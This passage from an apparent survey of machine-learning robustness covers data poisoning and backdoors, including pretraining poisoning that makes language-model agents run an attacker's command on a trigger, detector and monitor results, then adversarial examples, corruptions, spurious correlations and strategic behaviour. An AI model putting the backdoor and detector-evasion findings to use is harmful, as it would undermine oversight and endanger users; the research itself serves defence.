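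In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, attacks succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts for agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on just 1.4% of prompts, a much weaker effect than in the gibberish experiment, which used a tenth as many documents. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment can't show whether the number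 of poisoned documents required stays constant as the training data grow.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size for a different kind of poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. At the same 0.1% rate, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias after clean instruction tuning, while one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. These models were smaller than most of those Hu and colleagues used, and a general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger. It is still unclear whether poison survives better in larger models.

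### Label errors and other accidents

Honest datasets contain bad examples too, but random errors are much less harmful than chosen ones. Suppose a clerical fault reverses 10% of the hospital's labels at random. If an X-ray has a probability *p* of showing pneumonia, the faulty records give it a probability of

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

This is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the most probable label never changes, and a model with enough data can still learn the right rule. However, random label errors in the test data lower the measured accuracy, so a classifier that is really 92% accurate will score 83.6%. A backdoor in the test data has the opposite effect and makes a model look better than it is.

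Accidental labeling errors can also be systematic. If software that extracts labels from written reports always labels faint pneumonia as "healthy", a classifier trained on those labels learns to miss faint pneumonia, as it would if someone had poisoned the data for that purpose.

In language models, random corruption seems to do gradual damage that depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text without any particular target and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

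$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. Doubling the corrupted share multiplies the damage by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. Their corrupted shares were larger than those in most studies of backdoors, and the loss of quality was visible on ordinary text.

### Filtering and provenance

The most obvious defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated the worst damage an attacker could do to a model protected by outlier removal. Two image datasets were resilient, but 3% poison could raise the error on film reviews from 12% to 23%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented attacks designed to get past a range of filters. With 3% poison, the error rose to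 29% on the film reviews and from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against them, so filters need testing with adaptive attacks, as defences against altered inputs do.

Filters for backdoors also catch some attacks much better than others. *RPP* (2026) compares many detectors of poisoned images. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each of three detectors caught, with the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged in brackets. The Narcissus and Sleeper Agent attacks leave the poisoned images correctly labeled.

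| Detector | Fixed patch | Subtle warping | Narcissus | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8 (2.8) | 23.1 (10.6) | 9.3 (26.7) | 45.6 (17.9) |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 (5.6) | 59.6 (8.8) | 12.1 (8.5) | 61.3 (5.1) |
| ASSET | 89.9 (17.8) | 93.0 (11.7) | 92.1 (4.3) | 52.9 (15.4) |

If 400 of 80,000 training X-rays are poisoned with a fixed patch, activation clustering misses about nine of them and discards about 2,200 clean images. If the trigger is a subtle warp instead, it misses about 308 poisoned images, which may be enough for the attack to work.

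Graf and colleagues simulated planting false content in the comment sections of web pages. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 72% of the planted texts survived extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one public data pipeline. At those rates, about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry poison into the training data. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus. The filters are designed to remove low-quality text, so well-written poison can pass. Rewriting the training text with a language model removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

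Provenance checks trace where each training example came from and whether it has changed. They matter because some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the image at an address can change after the list is compiled. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images this way for about $60. Checking each image against a stored digital fingerprint would reveal the change, but not whether the original was already poisoned. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anybody can post without logging in, though this would also sacrifice some useful text.

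### Training that limits the damage

A robust training method reduces the influence of examples that fit badly, rather than judging examples in advance. Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which fits a regression, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, fits again on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. In most of their experiments, TRIM's error was within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. Two older methods from robust statistics sometimes did worse than no defence, because they were designed for random noise and the poisoned points resembled real ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) returned to the warfarin problem and found that a trimming method considerably reduced the number of unacceptable doses caused by a 2% poisoning rate.

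Trimming is harder when nobody knows the contamination fraction. In the example with ten false measurements at 1,000, removing only the five most extreme points leaves a mean of about 5, while removing 100 discards 90 genuine measurements. In real data, these may be the rare cases that are most important for training the model. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) confirms that not knowing the fraction adds to the difficulty of getting a reliable margin of error.

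Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change a prediction. According to *UTrace* (2024), most of them train a large ensemble of models. Suppose engineers divide the training data into 1,001 separate parts by a fixed rule, train a model on each, and let the models vote. One added example can affect only one model. If "pneumonia" wins by 700 votes to 301, then 199 poisoned examples can at worst make it 501 to 500, so "pneumonia" still wins. However, each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which usually lowers accuracy, and training a thousand large language models is infeasible. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks* instead certifies ordinary training procedures without changing them, but its optimisation problems tend to become intractable as models grow.

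### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to its training data. Souly and colleagues list several defences for this situation, including searching for inputs that act as triggers, removing suspicious neurons and fine-tuning on clean examples. They note that fine-tuning on clean examples can be ineffective for large models.

Standard benchmarks are little help in detecting poisoned models. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues scored within one point of clean ones on general tests, and those of Pallakonda and colleagues never mentioned the harmful action in their replies. Monitoring the agent's actions did work. A small classifier screened every command, and a language model reviewed those the classifier marked as critical. Together they caught every harmful command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the others. However, all the harmful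 commands were the same one in different conversations, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle a new one.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found the backdoor by making the model's output more random, which made the hidden behaviour appear without the trigger. An attacker can reduce this effect with additional training. Comparing the model's parameters with those of a clean model also worked, but the defender has to train the clean model with the same recipe, which is realistic for a model-sharing site but not for most users.

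Seddik and Seddik cite a 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable in principle when the attacker controls the whole training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through data alone are not hidden this well. In its tests on triggers made of one to ten strings, a defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as large a sample as the attacker had needed to plant the backdoor. The defender used a backdoored model to propose inputs likely to contain the trigger, but still had to get the correct labels elsewhere.

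## Whether protection against one failure helps against another

A network hardened against one kind of failure would also resist the others if robustness were a single property, rather than several that each need their own defence. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary a defence against one failure and measure another. Taori and colleagues, for example, found that robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over poorly to natural shifts. Most of these experiments use adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered in the most harmful way permitted.

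### Attacks and random noise

The closest link is between attacks and random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model's error rate on noisy images is reason to expect it to have adversarial examples.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, and an image at distance *d* from that boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* changes every pixel value, but only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also has standard deviation *σ*, however many pixels there are. The error rate on noisy copies is therefore *μ* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*), which gives

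$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at *σ* = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If an image had only three values, the noise would move it by about 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy copy. The difference is greater for larger images. Gilmer's *The Robustness Problem* calculates that a 1% error rate on random changes of size 79 implies an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5.

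The same formula gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing, because a flat boundary is the worst case the certificate has to allow for.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the formula's linear prediction. For example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

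### How far the argument from noise reaches

Ford and colleagues also give a theorem about noisy images that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets a share *μ* of an image's noisy copies wrong, with *μ* below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −*σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*) of an error. The theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error. For example, a classifier could be right about everything within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. It would err on about 1% of noisy copies at *σ* = 0.1, yet the clean image would have no adversarial example closer than 5.7. For clean images, then, the link is an observation about the networks tested.

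One network that had learned to resist attacks on handwritten digits was an exception to this pattern. It apparently resisted them by turning each pixel black or white. It scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% when random pixels went black, compared with 81.4%.

The formula also shows why a low error rate under noise is weak evidence of security against attacks. Cutting the error rate at *σ* = 0.1 from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested this on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. A small attack could fool them on about 90% of test images. The researchers tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to five times the size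 of the attack, and at least one change caused an error on only 2.6% of the images. If the boundary were flat, noise of that size would have to be about 11 standard deviations from its average to cross it. On ImageNet, attacks fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images, and random changes up to ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those.

The two studies disagree about training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce the share of images open to attack, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. A defence can increase the distance between an image and the nearest error without removing the error, so the studies may disagree partly because they used different measures.

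Testing with noise can still expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. An engineer can run this check in minutes without designing an adaptive attack, but for the reasons above, passing it is little evidence that a defence works.

### Attacks and other corruptions

Defences that help a model handle noise can make it worse at handling other corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness, such as a pale sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are the fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Random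 noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it disturbs the high ones disproportionately. Many kinds of blur remove high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones.

Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time and all of the same total size, and measured the error rate. An ordinary network was sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Adversarial training and training on noise both made networks far more resistant at high frequencies but somewhat less resistant at the lowest. These networks seem to have learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which works poorly when fog obscures those patterns.

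The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities of each corruption. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from it because the test included them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
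| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the averaging method. It raises mean accuracy by almost four points, but its mean corruption error is 108%, worse than the 100% of the ordinary network used as the reference. That measure compares the two networks' errors on each type of corruption separately, and on brightness the adversarially trained network makes about two and a half times as many errors as the ordinary one.

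Frequency does not fully explain when protection against one corruption helps against another. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the information it needs. AutoAugment did better than any single kind of noise and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, so variety in the training images seems to matter more than matching a particular frequency.

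Other studies have conflicting findings. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially fog and contrast. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. "Independent" is too strong a word for the results in the table, where adversarial training has large effects in both directions.

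Much of the conflict may come from the strength of the attacks used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier researchers had mostly used robust networks that were already trained. Kireev and colleagues trained their own on CIFAR-10 at several attack strengths. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% when the training attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual limit of 8/255. Training against the stronger attacks lowered accuracy on clean images enough to cancel the gain. The network that handles corruptions best is therefore different from the one that resists attacks best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training added at most about one point (47.5% to 48.4%), and on CIFAR-10, accuracy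 on the fog and contrast corruptions fell even at the best setting.

Kireev and colleagues also found that simple noise could match adversarial training if applied carefully. A network trained only on images with the same level of noise had its lowest loss near that level and did worse on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half of each training batch raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%, although the test favours this method because its corruptions include noise.

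### Attacks and spurious correlations

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. This training steers a network away from features that a small change can erase, but a spurious feature may be as hard to erase as a core one. For example, the water behind a bird covers much of the photograph, and an attack that can change each pixel's brightness by only a few steps will not turn it into land.

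Their theory concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number *Y* by multiplying the features *X* by weights *θ*. An attacker who can change the features by up to *ε*, measured in the ℓ<sub>*p*</sub> norm, raises the squared error to

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

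The attack thus adds a penalty on the size of the weights, in a norm *q* that depends on the attacker's norm *p*. Without an attacker, the best model puts no weight on spurious features, because *Y* depends only on the core ones. Under attack, spreading weight onto spurious features can be worthwhile because it reduces the penalty.

Take one core feature and one spurious feature that happens to equal it throughout the training data. The three models below then make identical predictions in training. The table shows how far an attack of size 1 can move each prediction. (The ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm adds up the absolute changes to all features.)

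| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack | ℓ<sub>2</sub> attack | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17, on a feature rescaled to be three times as large | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Sharing the weight helps against ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so sharing doesn't help in the second row. It does help in the third row, where the spurious feature is so large that the same change hardly affects it. If the correlation later reverses, the second and third models always predict zero, while the first is as accurate as before.

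Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the attacker's budget under the ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> norms. Under the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm, it grew only when the spurious features were larger than the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than an object's colour.

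They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two designs, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> and ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norms and five attack strengths. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds shows how much a network depends on the usual background. Nine of the ten ℓ<sub>2</sub> networks and five of the ten ℓ<sub>∞</sub> networks had a larger difference than an ordinary network. For a ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. On Waterbirds, where the researchers retrained only the last layer, the accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds widened for all ten ℓ<sub>2</sub> networks and six of the ten ℓ<sub>∞</sub> networks.

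Another of their tests is less convincing. They divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet's household objects by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks, while the matching ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant. But adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ImageNet, which alone can lower the ratio. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for their new ImageNet photographs, an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-50 (75.8%) keeps 84% of that accuracy, while one that matches the most strongly trained ℓ<sub>2</sub> version (56.1%) keeps only 75%. A fair comparison would need ordinary networks that are as inaccurate on ImageNet as the adversarially trained ones.

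In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, far more than a typical attack can undo, so a network can score well against attacks by relying on this kind of shortcut.

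### When adversarial changes reduce reliance on a shortcut

The trade-off has exceptions. Moayeri and colleagues found that some ℓ<sub>∞</sub> networks of a third, wider design relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, which their theory could not explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and simplify adversarial training to two steps. They fit a classifier to clean data and use it to alter every example, then fit a second classifier to the altered data. They compare the two on balanced data, where the spurious feature carries no information.

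Whether adversarial training reduces reliance on a spurious feature depends on how strongly that feature correlates with the label and how clearly each feature separates the classes. In an invented example, the core feature averages 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. The spurious feature averages 1.5 or −1.5, but its sign matches the label in only 70% of cases, so its average shift towards the label is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.6. An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack of 0.3 subtracts the same amount from both shifts, leaving 0.7 for the core feature and 0.3 for the spurious one. The ratio of the core shift to the spurious shift rises from about 1.7 to about 2.3, and a classifier fitted to the altered data relies more on the core feature. If the signs match in 95% of cases, the spurious shift is 1.35 before the attack and 1.05 after it, while the core shift again falls to 0.7, so the spurious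 feature's relative advantage grows instead.

This fits what Wang and colleagues report. With moderate bias, small ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes improved accuracy on balanced data across a wide range of settings. With severe bias, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly, and otherwise both ℓ<sub>∞</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes could do harm. These results match Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks and prominent spurious features are the dangerous cases, but differ in showing that ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Standard adversarial training gave matching results, but all the experiments used artificial data with two features, and nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background is in real photographs.

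### Attacks and poisoned data

A backdoor is a planted spurious correlation, so adversarial training might weaken or strengthen it. In an experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training on data that was at least 5% poisoned, and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) finds that the result depends on which changes the training attacks can make, and cites earlier work in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to backdoors. The size of the trigger could explain both outcomes. Training attacks that can add or erase the trigger teach the network not to rely on it, but a trigger too large for them to erase survives the attacks, so the network can still rely on it.

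Some triggers work on models that nobody has poisoned. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), adversarial training gives some protection against these too, but stronger training does not necessarily give more protection. Triggers succeeded 20% of the time on a network trained against ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes of up to 1, and 60% of the time on one trained against changes of up to 3.

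### One formula for many defences

Adversarial training and group training look unrelated, but both minimise the worst expected loss over a set 𝒰 of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

If 𝒰 contains only the training data, the maximum has no effect and the formula describes ordinary training.

To get adversarial training, let 𝒰 contain every dataset that results from moving each training input by at most *ε* and keeping its label. The changes to different inputs don't constrain each other, so the worst dataset is the one in which each input has undergone its own worst change. The maximum then moves inside the average:

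$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Group training is the case where 𝒰 contains every mixture of the predefined groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the maximum over mixtures is the loss on the worst group. If two groups have losses of 5% and 40%, an even mixture has a loss of 22.5%, and the worst mixture, which puts all its weight on the second group, has a loss of 40%.

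*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to a wider family of methods by separating three choices: a reference distribution, which data augmentation changes; a set of distributions around it; and a rule for dealing with that set. The rule can be to prepare for the worst case, as above, or to assume the best case, which suits training data with correctable errors.

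The shared formula protects a model only within the chosen set, so one defence is not sufficient. The first set contains slight pixel changes, which never move a waterbird onto land, and the second contains different mixtures of the groups, with every image unaltered. The experiments with backgrounds show that lowering the worst loss over the first set can raise it over the second. Merging the two sets would not fully solve this. The merged set would include unaltered images in any group proportions but attacked images only in the usual ones, so it would leave out datasets made up of attacked images from the minority group. Engineers could add those datasets, but enlarging the set cannot lower the worst loss, and the model may have to give up accuracy in likely conditions to prepare for unlikely ones.

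Hanselle and colleagues compared the methods within a single training procedure. On CIFAR-10 images with medium-severity corruption, ordinary training had an error rate of 25.1%. The best single method was Wasserstein DRO, which moves the training images in harmful directions much as adversarial training does. Its error rate was 16.7% when the researchers tuned it on other families of corruption. Giving more weight to hard examples did not help (25.3%). The order changed on a language task, where models learned which of two chatbot answers people found more helpful and were then tested on picking the less harmful one. With tuning on helpfulness data alone, training on inputs with added noise had the lowest error at 38.8%, followed by Wasserstein DRO at 40.1%. Ordinary training had an error of 49.0%, close to guessing.

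Combining methods often worked better than using any one alone. The best combination reduced the error on corrupted images from 16.7% to 14.8%, and combining more than three methods brought no further gain. Choosing the right method was harder. When the researchers picked a single method by its accuracy on clean images, it had a 24.4% error on corrupted images, while Wasserstein DRO tuned on the same clean images would have had 19.5%. Engineers therefore need some examples of the failure they expect, or of similar ones, to pick the right defence.

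### Results by defence and failure

In the table, "mixed" means the effect varied with the corruption, norm, strength or study, and "untested" means none of the named studies measured it.

| Defence | Attacks on inputs | Corruptions | Spurious correlations | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Help: Mądry and colleagues | Mixed: Yin and colleagues; Kireev and colleagues | Mostly harm with ℓ<sub>2</sub>: Moayeri and colleagues. Mixed with ℓ<sub>∞</sub>: Wang and colleagues | Mixed: *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* |
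| Training on noise | Mixed: Ford and colleagues; Sutton and colleagues | Mixed: Yin and colleagues | Untested | Untested |
| Varied augmentation (AutoAugment) | Untested | Help, except with pixelation: Yin and colleagues | Untested | Untested |
| Group training | Untested | Untested | Help: Gourabathina and colleagues | Untested |

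## How well the categories divide the field

Engineers need to know which failure they face before they can choose a suitable defence. The six categories make this difficult because their names describe different aspects of a failure. "Distortion" refers to what happened to an input, "drift" refers to when the data changed, and "attack" implies that somebody meant to cause an error. The table compares the categories on five questions.

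| Category | Which data change? | Does someone intend it? | Does it unfold over time? | Usual measure of harm | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation and distortion | Deployment | No | Not necessarily | Average accuracy | Change in the data |
| Drift | Deployment | Not necessarily | Yes | Average accuracy at each date | Change in the data |
| Spurious correlation | Deployment, where the correlation breaks | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Worst-group accuracy | Weakness in the model |
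| Edge cases and rare groups | Possibly neither | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Accuracy on the rare group | A kind of input that exposes a weakness |
| Attack on an input | Deployment | Yes | Not necessarily | Worst permitted change to each input | Change in the data |
| Poisoning | Training, and for a backdoor also deployment | Yes | Not necessarily | Average accuracy, or errors on chosen inputs | Change in the data |

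Only intent clearly separates categories, distinguishing natural distortion from attacks and poisoning. Most other pairs of categories can apply to the same event. If dust slowly builds up on an X-ray detector, the images show both distortion and drift. If a hospital gradually stops using breathing tubes, a classifier that relies on them as a cue fails through both drift and a spurious correlation.

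The table also has a gap. No category covers accidental damage to training data, such as the systematic labelling errors discussed alongside poisoning.

### Backdoors as planted spurious correlations

A breathing tube and a grey square added by an insider can mislead the X-ray classifier in the same way, because both predict the label in the training data but not after deployment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) therefore treats a backdoor trigger as an input feature that the attacker adds and correlates with a label.

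*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses this connection to filter text data. It gives words and sentence structures a z-score, which measures how far their association with a label departs from chance. If *n* examples contain a feature, *k* of them have a certain label, and a share *p* of all examples have that label, a standard form of the score is

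$$z = \frac{k-np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

Suppose 80% of the training X-rays are labelled "healthy" and 20% "pneumonia". If all 400 X-rays with the grey square are labelled "healthy", compared with 320 expected by chance, *z* is 80/8, or 10. If 160 of 400 X-rays with a breathing tube are labelled "pneumonia", compared with 80 expected by chance, *z* is also 10. The filter flags both features but doesn't identify the one somebody planted.

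In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can tell a planted backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". Unaltered datasets also contain such triggers. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

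Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$$

where *g(k)* is the model's average output on examples with the feature when *k* training examples contain it. Their method removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. But they also give a rare dog breed as an example of a feature with a rapid effect, because each new photograph of the breed greatly improves accuracy on it. The method could therefore remove examples that the model needs for a rare group.

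Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for accidental triggers in language models for program code. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target label and found that such triggers were common. A trigger could be an ordinary variable name that happened to occur with one label in the training data. Accidental triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to tell apart from clean inputs. The only defence tested that worked consistently was to make the model unlearn a trigger after it was found.

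In practice, the main difference between a backdoor and an accidental correlation is that an attacker controls the backdoor. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A backdoor attacker chooses which X-rays carry the square, but no attacker chooses which patients arrive without a breathing tube.

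### Strategic behaviour between drift and attack

When loan applicants learn a lender's rule and raise their credit scores to meet it, the data change over time, as in drift, but the change is deliberate, as in an attack. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes this as a distribution shift that the model determines through its effect on users.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, distinguish strategic people from attackers by what they want. An attacker chooses the change *δ* that maximises the model's loss. A strategic person chooses the change that maximises their own utility *u*:

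$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

If a strategic person's payoff *u* is 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every right one, that person is an ordinary attacker. A loan applicant instead gains from approval, whether or not it is the right decision, so a reliable applicant and the lender both want the loan approved.

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against opponents with different goals. Its accuracy was 45.5% when the opponent gained from any wrong label, 58.5% on average when only three wrong labels per class were useful, and 69.9% when only one was. With no opponent it scored 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. Training against an opponent who wants any error therefore sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily if the real one has narrower aims, but engineers who train against narrower aims risk guessing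 them wrongly.

Strategic behaviour also shades into ordinary drift, because a model's predictions are rarely the only thing that changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change. If D(θ) is again the distribution that a deployed model causes, and E<sub>t</sub> is the one that outside events produce at time *t*, the data come from

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-w_t)\,D(\theta)+w_t\,E_t$$

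where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the share that the model does not affect. A share of 0 means that all change is a response to the model, and a share of 1 means that none of it is.

The size of this share can determine whether retraining works. In the earlier example of a navigation service with strongly reacting drivers, the average journey was 75 − 1.5θ minutes and the forecasts never settled. Suppose the service pools these journeys with an equal number from a road where the forecast has no effect and the average is always 30 minutes. The pooled average is 52.5 − 0.75θ. Starting from 32, the forecasts go to 28.5, 31.1 and 29.2, and approach 30. If outside events keep moving the stable point, however, the forecasts have to keep adjusting to it. Lee and Zrnic prove a bound on the resulting extra loss that grows with the total distance the stable point moves.

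Changes in the correct label complicate the categories further. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) points out that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas people who respond to a model may change theirs, as loan applicants might by paying off debts. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) studies settings where changing the inputs can also change the outcomes, so two shifts are intertwined.

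Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats changes that a model causes as a form of concept drift, in the broad sense of any change in the process that generates the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that even adversarial attacks can be seen as performative prediction.

### Rare groups that lack the shortcut

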